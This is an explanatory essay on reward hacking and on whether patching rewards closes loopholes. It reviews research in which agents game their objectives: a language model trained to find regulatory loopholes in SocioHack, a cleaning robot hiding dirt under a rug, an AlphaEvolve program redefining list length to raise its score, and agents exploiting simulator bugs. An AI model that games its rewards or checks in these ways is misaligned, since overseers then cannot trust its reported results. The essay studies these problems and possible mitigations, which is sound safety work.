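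AI alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When a designer blocks the behaviour an objective favours, the new optimum is often a close variant just outside the block, since similar behaviours tend to have similar scores. Opening at the quiet hour for light parcels is one such variant, because the counter is technically open but the robot still does almost no work.

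The argument assumes that each patch removes one behaviour without changing the scores of the others, but some changes alter all the scores. In the last column, requests come at both hours whatever the robot does, and this single change moves the intended behaviour from last place to first.

If the robot can choose at random, there is always an alternative that scores better. After the designer bans a counter that never opens, opening it less often still scores higher. The same thing happened when the designer asked only for a witness with nonzero probability.

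### Can a patched reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when an increase in a proxy reward, the one the agent is trained on, can reduce the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable for uninteresting reasons, because both rewards rank all policies identically or because one of them gives every policy the same return.

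Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off.

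If policies can make random choices, this second proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. The first earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner, and the second earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable pairs of reward functions are the uninteresting ones. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so small changes in those frequencies can increase one reward while decreasing the other. The result also holds within the set of near-optimal policies and within the set of nearly deterministic ones.

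A patch usually changes the reward but not the set of policies, so the theorem implies that a patched reward is still hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. However, if the set of policies is finite, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, and the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. The designer still has to find that proxy, and a plausible guess can fail, as the attic-only proxy did.

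Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, because their definition counts even tiny losses and policies that no learner is likely to find. The theorem shows that patching cannot provide a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often a patched agent finds another exploit.

### A new rule after every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment with repeated patches. Their test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. They then trained a language model to score well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each training iteration has four steps:

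1. The model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, estimates their effects and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Other plans earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Gemini writes a patch for each successful loophole and adds it to the rules.

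After ten iterations, the model had found loopholes that matched 61 percent of the historical amendments. Those found by an untrained copy that received patches in the same way matched 43 percent. Training therefore extended the search beyond what patching alone achieved.

In the rules on drug patents, the sequence of patches resembled real history, in which regulators also closed one route and then faced another. The first patch closed a loophole that let drug makers obtain several 30-month delays to a generic competitor. Congress closed the same loophole in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. The model then switched to tactics such as reformulating a drug to prolong its protection, which proposed laws would restrict.

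A single plan can also combine several exploits. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten historical amendments. It included booking a flight with a layover at the real destination, carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from the booking. A patch against one tactic would have left the others available.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations for five sets of rules.

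| Rules | Loopholes found | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout training, 219 in all. But the best score in each of the five cases came in the first half of training, and in four of them no plan passed at the end. The patches lowered the scores that loopholes earned and eventually blocked almost every plan the model wrote. The final pass rates are rough because each iteration had only six plans, and we can't tell from them whether the patches also blocked plans that used no loopholes.

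According to Liu and colleagues, later plans often kept an old exploit and changed the wording to comply with the patches. They give drug patents and credit cards as examples but do not report what share of the loopholes followed this pattern. They attribute this pattern to patches that addressed the visible way of earning points but not the underlying mechanism.

Two features of the design make the exploit more likely to move. Each plan is rewarded for its rank among the six, so the model can gain from a better loophole even when every plan scores poorly. And Gemini wrote the patches; a careful human might have closed more loopholes on the first attempt.

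Gemini also acted as the simulator, so the model might have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Human annotators rated Gemini's translation of plans into actions reasonable about 90 percent of the time. When Liu and colleagues showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, it was right 54 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. However, training can reinforce a pattern that a model cannot identify when asked.

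Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by 20 delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but had little effect on how many historical loopholes it found in the end. Liu and colleagues also tried restricting the training itself, and they tested these restrictions on three sets of rules. The model found 70 percent of the historical loopholes without restrictions and 57 percent under the most effective one, which made its plans less varied.

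### Exploits that stayed closed

In accounts from other projects, some patches moved the exploit and others were lasting fixes. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it. The agents then developed strategies the designers wanted, such as blocking doorways with boxes. Later, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls, both by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

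In this case the patch stopped the agents from running away. The later exploits had a different cause, which the patch did not address. Before those exploits appeared, the designers also got useful behaviour, which a count of exploits would not show.

In the combat game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemies let the enemies' shields recover in order to damage them again. After the designers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

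A reward for novel screen images in *Pokémon Red* was simpler to fix. The agent stayed in its starting town to watch animated flowers and water, which kept producing new images. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as novel, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. All the unwanted reward came from small changes on the screen, so one threshold could exclude them all.

Experts searching for mathematical results face the same problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the function that calculates the score, but one program raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining what its length meant.

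Before each experiment, another AI agent checked the setup for known exploits. It caught common ones, but others still appeared regularly during the search. The mathematicians typically started with short runs, corrected the objective, and only later started runs of several days. Several of them published papers based on their results, so repeated patching can lead to useful work. Bäuerle and colleagues, who include developers of the system, do not report how many patches a typical problem needed.

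### A penalty that measures the whole gap

A patch has a better chance of lasting if its penalty equals the difference between the proxy and the true reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, builds an environment where the two are exactly equal. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and one bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

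The cost signal adds 1 whenever the robot covers dirt and 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end of the episode.

| What happens to a unit of dirt | Change in proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt gives an identity for the whole episode:

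proxy = true + cost.

If training subtracts λ times the cost, the total becomes

proxy − λ × cost = true − (λ − 1) × cost.

Below λ = 1, covering dirt still earns more than leaving it. At λ = 1, the total equals the true reward. Above 1, covering dirt lowers the score, and Osei uses λ = 2. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but the proxy and the cost together contain the same information. The patch therefore works only for a designer who can already measure the true outcome indirectly.

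Without the penalty, the trained robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. With the penalty, it covered none and delivered two of the four units, but a cost of 1 remained. Since it had covered nothing, the identity implies that it was still carrying one unit at the end, although Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt. The published totals also imply that the two robots ended with different sensor readings, but the results table lists 23 for both.

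Osei attributes the unfinished work to inefficient navigation. Discounting may also have contributed, because the identity applies to undiscounted totals, while the learner used a discount factor of 0.95. A penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps after a pickup is discounted to about 0.98, less than the immediate gain of 1. The robot could therefore increase its discounted return by picking up dirt early and never delivering it, even though this lowers the undiscounted total.

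The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty alone changed the robot's behaviour. Osei's remedy also included 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. The penalized robot also trained for 300 more episodes than the unpenalized one. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the unpenalized robot. Osei also trained on only one layout.

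Honest cleaning was also close to optimal under the unpatched reward. Over 20 random layouts, a scripted robot that covered dirt ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0, and one that delivered it ended with 23.9. A change after retraining may therefore reflect only which of two nearly tied policies the learner happened to find.

Osei also derives a guarantee for a version the paper does not test. If the environment stops the robot before its cost can exceed K, the true reward is always at least the proxy gain minus K. This does not prevent idling, since a robot that touches no dirt has a proxy gain, true reward and cost of 0. The incentive to clean still has to come from the reward for picking up dirt.

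### When does automatic repair stop?

If a designer cannot write down the gap between the specified reward and the intended one, human comparisons may help estimate it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. A person chooses the better run in each pair, and the program updates the correction.

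Several corrections could explain the same choice. The program could raise the reward for the preferred run or lower it for the rejected one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because designers often give too much reward to behaviour they failed to foresee. The program is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly.

They prove that if the policy stays the same after a repair, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective. The proof relies on regret, the return that a run gives up by making choices worse than the best available ones:

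1. The unchanged policy is optimal for the newly repaired reward, so its runs have no regret under that reward.
2. The repaired reward therefore never ranks a reference run above one of the policy's runs.
3. The repaired reward agrees with every human choice, and people have compared all of the policy's runs with all of the reference runs. They therefore never preferred a reference run.
4. Since people choose the run with less true regret, the policy must do at least as well as the reference.

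These assumptions are demanding because people must judge regret without error, and the comparisons must cover every run that either policy can produce. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. Even if it does stop, the repaired reward is unhackable only with respect to two policies, the current one and the reference. If the reference were a parcel robot that never opened its counter, the guarantee would not require any deliveries.

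The experiments covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a grid world with tomatoes to water. In the traffic task, the original reward for average speed led automated cars to block a slip road, keeping other vehicles from joining the motorway. The repair method beat the reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat every competing method by the end of training. A simulator supplied the preferences, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

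In three of the tasks, competing methods sometimes got worse or fluctuated as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy. The repaired rewards were more stable, but when the researchers trained for longer on the finished insulin reward, performance eventually declined. Longer training on the traffic and pandemic rewards did not hurt performance.

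### Which patches last?

A patch is more likely to last if the designer can list all the ways to exploit the objective. Osei could do this because each unit of dirt can end up in only four ways. If the robot could also push dirt off the grid, the sensor reading would rise without a delivery or a penalty, and the identity would fail. In SocioHack, the model can write any plan in ordinary language, so no such list exists.

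Designers can shorten the list by restricting what the agent controls. Suppose the parcel counter can open only at the busy hour, and the robot learns a parcel's weight only after it opens. Of the five behaviours in the first table, only the intended one and never opening the counter remain possible. One patch, a rule that the counter must open in every episode, is then enough, whereas the original robot needed four.

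If the designer cannot list the exploits, a penalty that grows with the harm covers more of them than a ban on known cases. Liu and colleagues multiplied penalties by 20, but those penalties applied to listed outcomes, such as an account suspension. A plan that avoided those outcomes received no penalty, however badly it defeated the purpose of the rules. Similarly, for language models trained against program verifiers, testing specifications with wrong outputs could expose weak ones that a ban on phrases such as "ensures true" let through.

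Even a penalty that covers the whole gap fails if the agent can falsify the evidence that triggers it. The parcel robot's manufactured requests and AlphaEvolve's redefined list both changed the evidence behind the score. Osei's simulator records every use of a rug, so the robot cannot hide that it used one. A real floor sensor that mistakes a rug for a clean floor would miss both the rug and the dirt under it. The designer would need other evidence, such as the weight of the bin, and would have to make sure that the robot could not fill the bin with anything but dirt.
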